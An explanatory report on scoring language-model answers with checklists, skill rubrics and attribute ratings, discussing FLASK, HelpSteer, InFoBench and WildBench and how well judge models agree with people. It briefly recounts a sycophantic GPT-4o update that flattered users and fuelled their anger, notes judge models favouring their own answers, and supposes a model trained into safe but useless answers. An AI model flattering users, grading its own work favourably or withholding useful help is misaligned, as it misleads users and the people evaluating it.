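# Checklists and skill rubrics for scoring instruction following and alignment in language models

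## What a single overall score hides

Checklists and skill rubrics are tools for grading the text that language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, write in response to prompts. Developers want to know whether an answer does what the prompt asked (instruction following) and whether the model behaves as its makers and users intend, usually by being helpful, truthful and harmless (alignment). They commonly give each answer one score or pick the better of two answers. Checklists and skill rubrics replace that one judgment with several. Teachers have faced the same choice in grading student essays for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

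### How people and models grade open-ended answers

For some prompts, a program can check the answer, such as whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. Most prompts can't be checked this way. For example, thousands of different letters would satisfy someone who asks for a short complaint to a landlord, so a judge has to read the letter and assess it. The judge may be a person or a second language model.

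Judges can score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or choose between two answers to the same prompt, which is called a pairwise preference. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both methods in ChatGPT, where users click thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer and state preferences between answers shown side by side.

The largest collection of human preferences comes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of different models. By mid-2026, it had gathered more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations (Arena, 2026). Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, which gives each language model a single rating *r*, whatever the voters' reasons. The chance of model A beating model B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal ratings mean even odds, and a wider gap makes the higher-rated model more likely to win.

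Human votes arrive slowly, while judge models are fast and cheap. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, calls judge models the default approach for evaluating text at scale. Even Arena added model-made ratings in July 2026, for use while votes on a new model accumulate. But in September 2026 Arena reported that judge models pick their own answers 70% more often than people do.

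In all of these cases the judge delivers an overall score, meaning one number or one preference for the whole answer.

### A gain and a loss that cancel

Suppose a developer trains a model to follow constraints in prompts, such as length limits and required formats. Before and after the training, the developer grades its answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| Quality | Before | After | Change |
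|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint following | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Factuality | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Readability | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| **Mean** | **3.75** | **3.75** | **0** |

The four scores add up to 15 both times, so the mean stays at 3.75. The training had its intended effect and also made the answers wordier, but someone who looks only at the mean will conclude that it did nothing. The developer would want to know about the wordiness and might be able to fix it.

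The mean correctly shows that a user who cares equally about all four qualities is no better off with the new model. But it measures only whether the model improved overall, not whether the training method achieved its purpose.

Even that verdict depends on the weights. In this example, the change in the weighted mean equals the weight on constraint following minus the weight on conciseness. With a weight of 0.4 on constraint following and 0.2 on each of the others, the weighted mean rises from 3.6 to 3.8. It falls from 3.8 to 3.6 if conciseness gets the 0.4 instead.

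A judge who gives a whole answer a "4" has weighed some qualities against others, but unlike the weights in a computed mean, these are not recorded. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a list of criteria without weights does not determine which reply is better. One reply to "How can I get to campus?" names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other names a single option and stays within twelve words. Each reply passes two of the four criteria. Under one set of weights the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under another set the second wins by the same margin.

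Judge models can pick an overall winner even when they have no rule for weighing one criterion against another. Pan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers in which each was better on something, without specifying how to weigh the trade-off. The model named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it never stated the assumption behind its choice. When it was explicitly told to withhold a verdict on such conflicts, the number fell from 176 to zero. The failure therefore came largely from the lack of a rule for handling these conflicts, at least on these short, artificial tasks with a strong judge.

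An overall score can hide a gain on some criteria even when no others get worse. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) report a test of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, on 40 scenarios from industrial maintenance. Switching on extended reasoning raised the score for clarity from 61% to 92% and cut hallucinations, or invented facts, from 12% to 5%. Scores for retrieving data and for taking the right steps in the right order did not change, and the overall mean was similar with reasoning on and off. Averaging alone can produce this sort of result. On a rubric with six equally weighted criteria, a gain of 31 points on one of them raises the mean by only about five, which can easily be too little to distinguish from random variation with 40 scenarios.

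Human votes also miss qualities that voters cannot easily see, such as accuracy, because few people check facts before they vote. In July 2026 Arena published an audit of more than 2 million claims from real conversations, which used search agents to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. It found that human preference and factuality were only weakly correlated. Preference ratings had been climbing for nearly every provider, but only OpenAI had improved steadily on factuality over the same period. A long answer full of facts can win the vote because it looks thorough, even if it contains errors, while a refusal can lose despite making no false claims. Arena now offers a ranking that combines preference and factuality into one score, with a default weight of 25% on factuality that readers can see and change.

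Splitting an overall score helps only with qualities that somebody thought to list. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before the launch, the results had generally looked good, both in the company's internal evaluations and in an A/B test with a small group of users. A few expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update. It began to withdraw it three days later. The company had separate evaluations for mathematics, coding, chat and personality before the launch, but none that tracked sycophancy.

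### Holistic, analytic and atomic judgments

Educators distinguish scoring methods by how finely they divide up quality. The oldest is holistic scoring, which Haswell and Elliot, in a history of the method, define as giving a whole essay a single mark, with no separate marks for its aspects. They write that enthusiasm for it peaked in the 1980s and that it survives in large-scale testing, where many find a quick reading of the whole piece more useful than a count of its features. The alternative is analytic scoring, in which the reader marks each aspect separately. *The Use of Holistic versus Analytic Scoring for Large-Scale Assessment of Writing* (Hunter, Jones and Randhawa, 1996) compared the results of the two methods in Saskatchewan's schools.

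*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to language models and adds a third, finer level, the atomic judgment. An atomic criterion is a single yes/no proposition, so the judge decides only whether it holds, without rating the degree. Take the prompt "In at most 100 words, explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and end with a question." The same answer might be scored as follows at each level.

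| Grain | What the judge decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | How good is the answer? | 4 out of 5 |
| Analytic | How good is it on each named quality? | Factuality 5, readability 4, constraint following 3 |
| Atomic | Does each particular statement hold? | At most 100 words: yes. Ends with a question: no. |

A developer can't tell from the holistic 4 what to fix. The analytic scores show that the problem is with constraints, and the atomic verdicts identify which constraint the model missed. Finer-grained scoring requires more judgments, and it carries the risk that an answer can satisfy every item on a list and still be a poor explanation of why the sky is blue.

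A *split score* is any score built from several separate judgments of the same answer, whether analytic or atomic. A *skill rubric* is a scale that judges use to rate one named skill across many prompts, with a description of what earns each level. FLASK, a 2023 evaluation, works this way. An *attribute* is a fixed quality, such as correctness or verbosity, that judges rate for every answer. A *checklist* is a list of criteria for one prompt, and each criterion is an *item*. WildBench, a collection of user requests, comes with checklists of this kind. A *subscore* is the result for one skill, one attribute or one group of items. Many papers use "rubric" for what this report calls a checklist.

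### What agreement with human raters shows

Splitting a score produces more numbers, each of which could be wrong. Researchers usually check a judge model by comparing its scores with people's scores, and they mostly report two kinds of statistic.

A correlation measures whether the answers that people rate higher also get higher scores from the judge. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. It does not show how strict the judge is. If people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the judge scores every answer one point lower. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the gap between the two sets of scores. Constant strictness does not affect a comparison of two models, since it lowers both scores equally, but it is a problem when a score has to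 reach a pass mark.

Correlation has a worse problem with subscores. Good answers tend to be good in many respects, so a general impression will correlate with nearly any subscore. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language writing, found that a human rater's scores for logicality correlated at 0.723 with the reference scores for logicality, while the same rater's overall scores correlated with them at 0.762. The pattern also held for the complexity of the writing and for willingness. A high correlation with human scores for factuality, for example, is therefore weak evidence that a judge assessed factuality. The judge's general impression of the answer may have raised all the separate scores, an effect psychologists call *halo*.

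The other kind of statistic measures how often two judges give the same verdict, corrected for chance. If 95% of answers satisfy an item, two judges who say "yes" at random 95% of the time, without reading anything, will agree on about 90% of answers. Chance-corrected agreement counts only the agreement beyond that level. On its best-known version, Cohen's kappa, 0 means the judges agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

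Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score drastically. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students read a model's analyses of human rights cases and marked whether each of four legal steps was present. The students agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was 0.14. Nearly every analysis contained nearly every step, so chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. The students may still have been careful, but too few steps were missing for the 97% to show that they would have noticed one. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with a smaller gap, where raw agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.59.

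Correlation and kappa each miss something, so some researchers require both. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) starts with correlation, then compares a judge's kappa with 0.801, the average among its human raters.

These statistics concern two separate properties. *Reliability* is how consistently an answer gets the same verdict when the same judge or a different one grades it again. *Validity* is how well a score reflects the quality it is named after. A judge that scored factuality by counting citations would be perfectly reliable, since it would return the same result every time, but not valid, since it would be measuring citations rather than factuality.

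Raina and colleagues found something close to this split. On how thorough each legal step was, three judge models from different companies agreed with one another far more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale). Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. They conclude that the judge models are reliable but not valid. That warning is probably right, but some of the gap must come from the students, because raters who barely agree beyond chance produce an average too noisy for any judge to correlate with strongly. For this reason, *BenGER* treats the reliability of its human reviewers as the ceiling on how closely a judge can match them.

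Agreement with established labels doesn't prove that a score is valid either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scorers blind to the quality being measured still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

Someone comparing two training methods still needs to know whether separate scores reveal a gain that an overall score would average away, and whether those scores can be trusted. In the example of the four qualities, the rise from 3 to 4 on constraint following is meaningful evidence of improvement only if a second grading would show it again, and if it came from the answers following the constraints better rather than from the judge liking them for other reasons.

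## Scoring named skills and attributes

Before answers can be scored on constraint following, factuality, readability and conciseness, as in the example above, someone has to choose those four qualities. In 2023 two research groups tried to name qualities that would suit almost any prompt. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) listed 12 skills and scored each answer on the three that mattered most for its prompt. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, had people rate every answer on the same five attributes.

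### How FLASK scores an answer

Ye and colleagues sorted their 12 skills under four abilities.

| Ability | Skills, and what the judge asks |
|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Correctness: is the final answer right? Robustness: is the reasoning free of contradictions and missed cases? Efficiency: does it avoid redundant steps? |
| Background knowledge | Factuality: are the facts accurate and supported? Commonsense understanding: does the answer fit how the world works? |
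| Problem handling | Comprehension: does the answer meet the prompt's requirements? Insightfulness: is it original? Completeness: does it explain enough? Metacognition: does it admit what the model doesn't know or can't do? |
| User alignment | Readability: is it well organized? Conciseness: does it leave out what the reader doesn't need? Harmlessness: does it avoid bias and danger? |

Comprehension is the closest of these to instruction following.

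The researchers collected 1,740 instructions from 122 existing datasets, each with a reference answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, read each instruction and picked the three skills it most required. Human reviewers checked its choices for 200 instructions and accepted 95% of them. Without the limit of three, GPT-4 tended to pick readability and comprehension for nearly every instruction. But with the limit, any skill GPT-4 doesn't pick for an instruction goes unscored. If a training method made a model's solutions to logic puzzles harder to read, the readability score would barely change.

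The judge, a person or GPT-4, then sees the instruction, the reference answer, the model's answer and a rubric for each of the three skills. For logical correctness, a completely wrong answer gets a 1, an answer with errors that take considerable effort to fix gets a 3, and a fully accurate answer gets a 5. GPT-4 has to write its reasons before it gives a score. Averaging the scores for each skill produces a profile of the model. With three scores per instruction, each model gets 5,220 scores, an average of about 435 per skill, though comprehension has far more than harmlessness or metacognition.

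Ye and colleagues replaced the general rubrics with questions specific to each prompt for the 89 hardest instructions, which include chess problems and advanced mathematics. GPT-4 wrote up to five subquestions for each instruction, and the researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant ones. The judge still rated each subquestion from 1 to 5, so the method combines the graded scores of a skill rubric with the prompt-specific questions of yes/no checklists such as InFoBench's.

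### How well the skill scores match people's

To test the method, ten raters from KAIST, a South Korean university, scored four models' answers to 200 instructions. GPT-4 scored the same answers in several ways, including an overall score for which it was also given the reference answer.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Correlation with people (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| Score each skill, with everything supplied | 0.732 |
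| The same without descriptions of the score levels | 0.696 |
| The same without writing reasons first | 0.683 |
| Give one overall score, with the reference answer | 0.673 |
| Score each skill without the reference answer | 0.566 |

Splitting the score by skill raised the correlation by 0.059, but removing the level descriptions eliminated more than half of that gain. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation by 0.166, nearly three times as much as splitting raised it. A developer who can make only one improvement should probably write reference answers. The benefit of splitting also depended on the judge. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as judge, splitting left the Pearson correlation almost unchanged (0.449, compared with 0.450 for the overall score) but raised the rank correlation from 0.360 to 0.424.

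The comparison also puts the overall score at a disadvantage. People had scored individual skills, so Ye and colleagues copied the judge's single score to every skill before computing the correlation. Suppose a person gives an answer 5 for readability, 3 for completeness and 2 for logical correctness. An overall 3 is a reasonable summary, but once copied it misses readability by two points and correctness by one, and no single number could match all three. Some skills also get higher scores than others from nearly everyone, and a judge that scores them separately can reproduce that pattern. The result therefore shows that the judge's skill scores predict people's skill scores better than its overall score does, but not that they measure overall quality better. A fairer test would average each person's skill scores and see which of the judge's methods came closer to that average.

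Ye and colleagues also tested whether padding an answer changes its score. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite its own answers to the 89 hardest instructions at greater length while keeping the content, and counted how often GPT-4 gave both versions the same score. They left out completeness and conciseness, which should depend on length. Overall scores changed most often, skill scores less often, and scores on the prompt-specific subquestions least often. This is good evidence that narrower questions make a judge harder to sway with extra words, at least for one model's answers, but it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

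Across 12 models, average answer length still correlated strongly with scores for insightfulness (0.763), but only weakly with scores for logical correctness (0.147). The correlation with insightfulness may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers, or models that write more may have offered more original ideas.

Human raters also agree more on some of the 12 skills than on others. The table gives the raters' chance-corrected agreement and the correlation between their scores and GPT-4's. The last three columns compare two models on the full set of instructions, with GPT-4 as judge.

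| Skill | Agreement among people | GPT-4's correlation with people | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 0.569 | 0.780 | 2.26 | 3.94 | 1.68 |
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.896 | 2.57 | 3.77 | 1.20 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.500 | 0.640 | 2.85 | 4.26 | 1.41 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.747 | 3.37 | 3.90 | 0.53 |
| Commonsense | 0.562 | 0.816 | 3.48 | 4.13 | 0.65 |
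| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.575 | 3.54 | 3.98 | 0.44 |
| Insightfulness | 0.363 | 0.587 | 3.03 | 3.28 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.656 | 3.44 | 3.79 | 0.35 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.827 | 3.45 | 3.77 | 0.32 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.223 | 4.65 | 4.86 | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.507 | 4.36 | 4.56 | 0.20 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.755 | 4.50 | 4.90 | 0.40 |
| **Mean** | | | **3.46** | **4.10** | **0.64** |

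People agreed fairly well about logical correctness and hardly at all about readability. This is probably partly because nearly every answer was readable, which lowers chance-corrected agreement, as with the law students' marks. The agreement of 0.296 on comprehension is more worrying for measuring instruction following, because it means people often disagreed about how well an answer had met the prompt's requirements.

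When GPT-4 scored the same answers three times, agreement among its scores was 0.835, well above the 0.488 among people. But when Ye and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as judges, agreement among the three was only 0.471. A model's consistency is therefore a poor guide to whether another judge would give the same score.

### What the profiles showed

Vicuna and WizardLM are open models trained on answers from GPT-3.5. Vicuna scored an average of 0.64 below GPT-3.5, but the gap ranged from 0.20 on conciseness to 1.68 on logical robustness. WizardLM's profile was similar. From these separate skill scores, Ye and colleagues concluded that both models had learned to imitate GPT-3.5's style but not its logic or knowledge, a difference that an overall score would not have shown.

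The evidence that models such as Vicuna and WizardLM lacked GPT-3.5's logic is stronger than the evidence that they matched its style. Readability scores were close to the maximum for every model, which left little room for a gap, and human raters barely agreed on them. Metacognition is a better example of successful imitation, because raters agreed on it reasonably well and WizardLM scored 3.88, slightly above GPT-3.5. With Claude as judge, Vicuna and similar models closed much of the gap in logic and factuality. Ye and colleagues attributed this to Claude's own weakness in those areas, since their human raters, like GPT-4, had found a large gap.

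Skills also improved at different rates as models grew. The evidence comes from four sizes of Tülu, another family of open models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The three logical skills improved quickly with size, while readability, harmlessness and metacognition improved slowly. Metacognition barely improved beyond 7 billion parameters, insightfulness beyond 13 billion, and conciseness beyond 30 billion.

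FLASK also produced an early before-and-after comparison of a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are predicted to prefer. StableVicuna is a version of Vicuna trained further by this method. It scored 0.04 to 0.09 points higher than Vicuna on the three logical skills and 0.07 to 0.34 lower on the other nine, and the mean fell from 3.54 to 3.39. The apparent gain in logical ability, which an overall score would have hidden, is too small to trust. Vicuna scored 2.61 for logical efficiency in this comparison but 2.85 in the paper's main results. Both scores appear to be for the same model, yet they differ by 0.24, which is six times the apparent gain of 0.04.

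These models and the version of GPT-4 that judged them all date from mid-2023 or earlier. The scores don't describe current models, so the method is now more useful than the results. A current judge might well agree with people more closely.

### The HelpSteer attributes

FLASK evaluates models, while NVIDIA collected the HelpSteer ratings mainly to train them. Developers use such ratings to build a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and then use its predictions to train another model. If the ratings don't specify what makes an answer helpful, the reward model may learn to favor something merely correlated with helpfulness, such as length.

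For the original HelpSteer, about 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 answers on a scale from 0 to 4. They scored five attributes:

- **Helpfulness**, an overall score for the answer.
- **Correctness**, meaning that it has all the relevant facts and no errors.
- **Coherence**, or how clear and consistent it is.
- **Complexity**, from something anyone could write to something that takes deep expertise.
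- **Verbosity**, or how much detail it gives.

A higher score isn't always better. Complexity and verbosity describe the answer, and the right amount depends on the user.

Each answer in the original dataset had only one annotator. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the attributes and the scale but hired about 1,000 annotators and had at least three rate each answer. The new dataset has 21,362 answers, two for each prompt. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness in both datasets, and how well the HelpSteer2 annotators agreed (kappa, weighted so large disagreements count more).

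| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Some of the rise in agreement was a real improvement, because NVIDIA clarified its instructions and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Much of it, however, came from selecting ratings that already agreed. NVIDIA collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three closest to one another, and then dropped prompts on which the annotators still disagreed widely about helpfulness. This removed about half of all the ratings. Such filtering would raise agreement even among people who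 guessed at random. It makes sense for training data, where noisy ratings do harm, but the final figures overstate how well two new annotators would agree on a new answer.

### What a near-duplicate attribute adds

In the original HelpSteer data, the four specific attributes together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues called a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so the other three attributes add only about 0.3 percentage points. Their contributions were statistically significant, but with 37,120 answers even a tiny contribution will be.

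The overlap is even greater in HelpSteer2, where correctness alone explains 89% of the variation in helpfulness. The same annotators gave both ratings, so a halo effect may have made the two qualities look more closely related than they are.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra attributes help a reward model. They trained one model to predict all five attributes and another to predict only helpfulness, then compared them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer to tell apart. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 and the five-attribute model 92.4. The five-attribute model scored higher only on the hardest chat prompts, 85.5 to 84.2. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the extra ratings made the reward model more accurate. The researchers still saw some value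 in the ratings because they show, for instance, that an answer is long but simple.

A near-duplicate attribute can also distort an average. HelpSteer2 scores answers during training with the formula 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same in this data, so one quality effectively carries 76% of the weight. HelpSteer2 uses these weights because they worked well on RewardBench, but someone who averaged five attributes might give one quality double weight without noticing.

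When two ratings normally move together as closely as correctness and helpfulness do, a small difference between them is likely to be mostly noise. If a new training method raises correctness by 0.1 and leaves helpfulness unchanged, that is weak evidence that the answers became more accurate but no more useful.

A rating that nearly duplicates another can still reveal problems the other misses, because their correlation describes a particular set of answers and can change with the next set. Between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the models that wrote the answers improved and the average coherence score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness then fell from 0.635 to 0.498. New training could likewise weaken the correlation between correctness and helpfulness, for example if a model learned to give only answers that are safe and true but useless. A developer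 who had dropped the helpfulness rating as redundant would see steady correctness scores and miss the problem.

Verbosity is almost useless for predicting helpfulness in HelpSteer2, so scoring it adds information that the helpfulness score lacks, such as whether training has made a model wordier.

### Whether any fixed list can be enough

Twelve skills or five attributes will leave something out. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem to this effect. The theorem applies to any finite list of criteria, c₁ to cₙ, each of which assigns a number to every pair of prompt and answer. For any such list, there is some true standard of quality, R, that a weighted sum of the criteria, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β, cannot predict at all, whatever the weights. With the best weights, the sum always equals the average of R, and its expected squared error equals the variance of R.

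For example, suppose there are two criteria, whether the answer uses technical terms and whether the person asking is a specialist. Good answers use technical terms for specialists and avoid them for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the technical answers are good, and so are half of the plain answers, half of the answers to specialists and half of the answers to other people. Neither criterion correlates with quality, so no weighted sum of the two does better than guessing "half good" for every answer.

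In the general proof, each criterion is a list of numbers, one for each possible pair of prompt and answer. Each list is a direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are pairs. A few criteria span only a small part of that space, so there is always a direction at right angles to all of them. A standard of quality that points in that direction has zero correlation with every criterion.

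The theorem is correct, but it proves only that the list fails to capture some standard, which may not matter to anyone. It also applies only to weighted sums. In the example, a judge who considered both criteria together would get every answer right.

The proof doesn't favor CARMO, the alternative that Gupta and colleagues propose, either. In CARMO, a language model writes new criteria for each prompt and then scores the answer on them. The score on the first criterion written for each prompt is still a number for every pair of prompt and answer, and so are the scores on the second and the third. These scores also form a finite list, so the same proof supplies a standard that they miss. Criteria written for the prompt may well be better in practice, but experiments have to show that. Gupta and colleagues describe their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, rather than a refutation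 of how those criteria perform in real settings.

The experiments mostly show small gains. They compared CARMO with an ordinary overall judgment and with Prometheus, which uses a rubric set in advance, by how often the judge model picked the answer people preferred. With GPT-4o as judge, CARMO was right 93.3% of the time on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against 91.4% for Prometheus and 88.5% for the overall judgment. On two tests of general chat, it led both methods by about one to three points. With GPT-4 as judge, CARMO and the overall judgment tied on one of the chat tests.

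Results on the hardest chat prompts in RewardBench varied more. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 85.7% when it used CARMO instead of an overall judgment, but GPT-4's fell from 79.9% to 78.0%. Criteria written for each prompt seem to help on average, though not reliably, and a fixed rubric was rarely much worse.

A model that writes its own criteria may write different ones each time, a problem that a fixed list avoids. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, judgments were generally more accurate when the model wrote the criteria first and applied the same ones to every answer. Using the same criteria also matters when comparing two training methods, because a difference in scores could otherwise come from the criteria rather than the answers.

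### What newer work uses instead

By 2025 NVIDIA had moved away from attribute ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that a developer can't locate a mistake from a low correctness score, especially in an answer of several thousand words. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and had three to five of them comment on each answer. Each comment starts with a rating on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful" and gives reasons in two to ten sentences. Other annotators then used the comments to improve the answers. The format keeps an overall score and replaces the attribute scores with an explanation, which is more useful for revising an answer but harder to average across thousands of answers.

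A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), contains 40,476 overall preferences between pairs of answers. With it, the best-known series of attribute ratings again uses overall judgments to train reward models.

Developers still use named attributes when they want to control a particular quality. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's behavior without retraining it, uses HelpSteer to test whether the method can make answers more helpful, more coherent and less verbose at the same time. Fixed lists also suit evaluations whose tasks are all of the same kind, such as the industrial maintenance test described earlier, which has six criteria.

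For open-ended prompts, many researchers now write criteria to fit the task. Chen and colleagues describe several sources for these criteria, including the constraints stated in a prompt, mistakes that models have made before, differences between competing answers, and professional standards such as statutes. Their survey still lists recent evaluations that rate named dimensions, such as PRBench (2025). But they find yes/no criteria the natural choice when a prompt sets requirements that a judge can check one at a time.

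## Scoring a checklist written for each prompt

Benchmarks that use a checklist for each prompt score answers in different ways. InFoBench counts how many items an answer satisfies. WildBench shows the checklist to a judge, who then gives a single overall score. HealthBench assigns points to each item, including negative points for harmful advice.

### Counting satisfied items

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. About half the instructions form the Easy Set, which comes from an existing dataset and averages 2.7 questions per instruction. The rest form the Hard Set, which is new, covers 72 subject areas and averages 6.3. An expert wrote the questions for each instruction, and a second expert reviewed them until both agreed that each question was clear and covered a single requirement.

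One Hard Set instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. The judge must answer "no" to the question about length if even one review runs to two sentences, just as it would if all ten did. FLASK allowed partial credit because its judge rated subquestions from 1 to 5.

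The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of questions for instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the model's answer to instruction i satisfies question j and 0 if it doesn't. DRFR is therefore the share of all questions that get a "yes".

The formula pools the questions, so instructions with many requirements count for more. Suppose a model satisfies both questions for one instruction and four of the eight for another. Its DRFR is 6/10, or 0.6, but the average of the two instructions' ratios is 0.75. In InFoBench, the Hard Set supplies 69% of the questions from just under half of the instructions, and this extra weight is enough to change the order of two models.

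| Model | Easy Set | Hard Set | DRFR | Plain mean of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.6 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

Neither average is wrong, but a developer who compares two training methods should choose one before seeing the results.

Qin and colleagues also labelled every question with the type of constraint it tests: content, format, number, style or language. All six models they tested did best on content and style and worst on number and language. Only about 19% of the questions involve a number, so a gain on those questions alone would raise DRFR by less than a fifth of that gain.

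Later benchmarks have kept the yes/no questions but changed how researchers produce or weight them. *TOWER* (2024) gives InFoBench's questions different weights and has GPT-4-Turbo arrange each instruction's requirements in a tree. For *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o extracted the questions, and two annotators checked the questions for a tenth of the instructions. *VCG-Bench* (2026) adapts DRFR to diagrams, and its judge checks each requirement against the code that produces the diagram.

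### Whether people agree more about items

Three experts scored five models' answers to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and then by answering the yes/no questions. For each instruction and each pair of models, Qin and colleagues recorded which model each expert scored higher, or that the two tied. They then measured the experts' agreement on these outcomes with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more raters.

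| How the experts scored | Easy Set | Hard Set | All 50 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, 1 to 5 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Share of items satisfied | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

Agreement was nearly twice as high with the checklist. The paper describes the advantage as particularly clear on the Hard Set, but the gap in its figures is larger on the Easy Set.

Some of the improvement may have come from the order of the tasks. The experts gave their overall ratings before seeing the checklist, to avoid being influenced by it, so they had already read every answer once when they reached the yes/no questions. The checklist also listed what all three experts should look for, while the 1-to-5 scale used general phrases such as "mostly accurate". Overall ratings might have agreed more if the experts had seen the checklist first. Scoring by checklist produced more consistent comparisons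 than an ordinary overall rating, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to counting the items.

The experts often disagreed on individual questions, which the overall kappa of 0.532 does not show. For 30% to 40% of the questions, one expert disagreed with the other two on at least two of the five models' answers. Some questions contain wording that people interpret differently, such as "around 250 words" or an "appealing" title.

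Qin and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the full benchmark. On the 50 instructions that the experts had scored, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions, compared with 84% for crowd workers. It cost $19.40, while the experts cost $1,416. GPT-4 reversed the order of two models in only 3% of comparisons, but in another 38% it either declared a winner where the experts had a tie or missed a difference they had found, which matters when looking for small effects. It also made some basic mistakes, such as accepting a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters.

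With a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, every model's DRFR was 4 to 6 points lower, but the models ranked in the same order. Scores from different judges therefore shouldn't be compared directly, even if the questions are the same.

### WildBench's checklist as a guide

The Allen Institute for AI built *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) from more than a million conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers removed tasks that three language models all rated as easy, and human reviewers discarded nonsensical ones, which left 1,024. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each task, and people reviewed the checklists.

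One user wanted an essay on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people in shaping the future. Lin and colleagues give six of the questions for this task:

- Is the essay longer than 1,200 words?
- Is the language beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary?
- Does it include a significant amount of factual and empirical data?
- Does it refer to the role of young people?
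- Does it include ancient Indian historical references?
- Is it clearly and logically structured?

The user asked for everything on this list except a clear structure. None of the six questions covers whether the data are accurate, so an essay full of invented statistics could satisfy them all.

WildBench's judge, GPT-4-Turbo, reads the conversation, the answer and the checklist. It writes down the answer's strengths and weaknesses and then gives one score from 1 to 10. It is supposed to use the checklist as a guide, but its instructions include the line "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". It doesn't have to give a verdict on each checklist question, and no formula connects the questions to the score.

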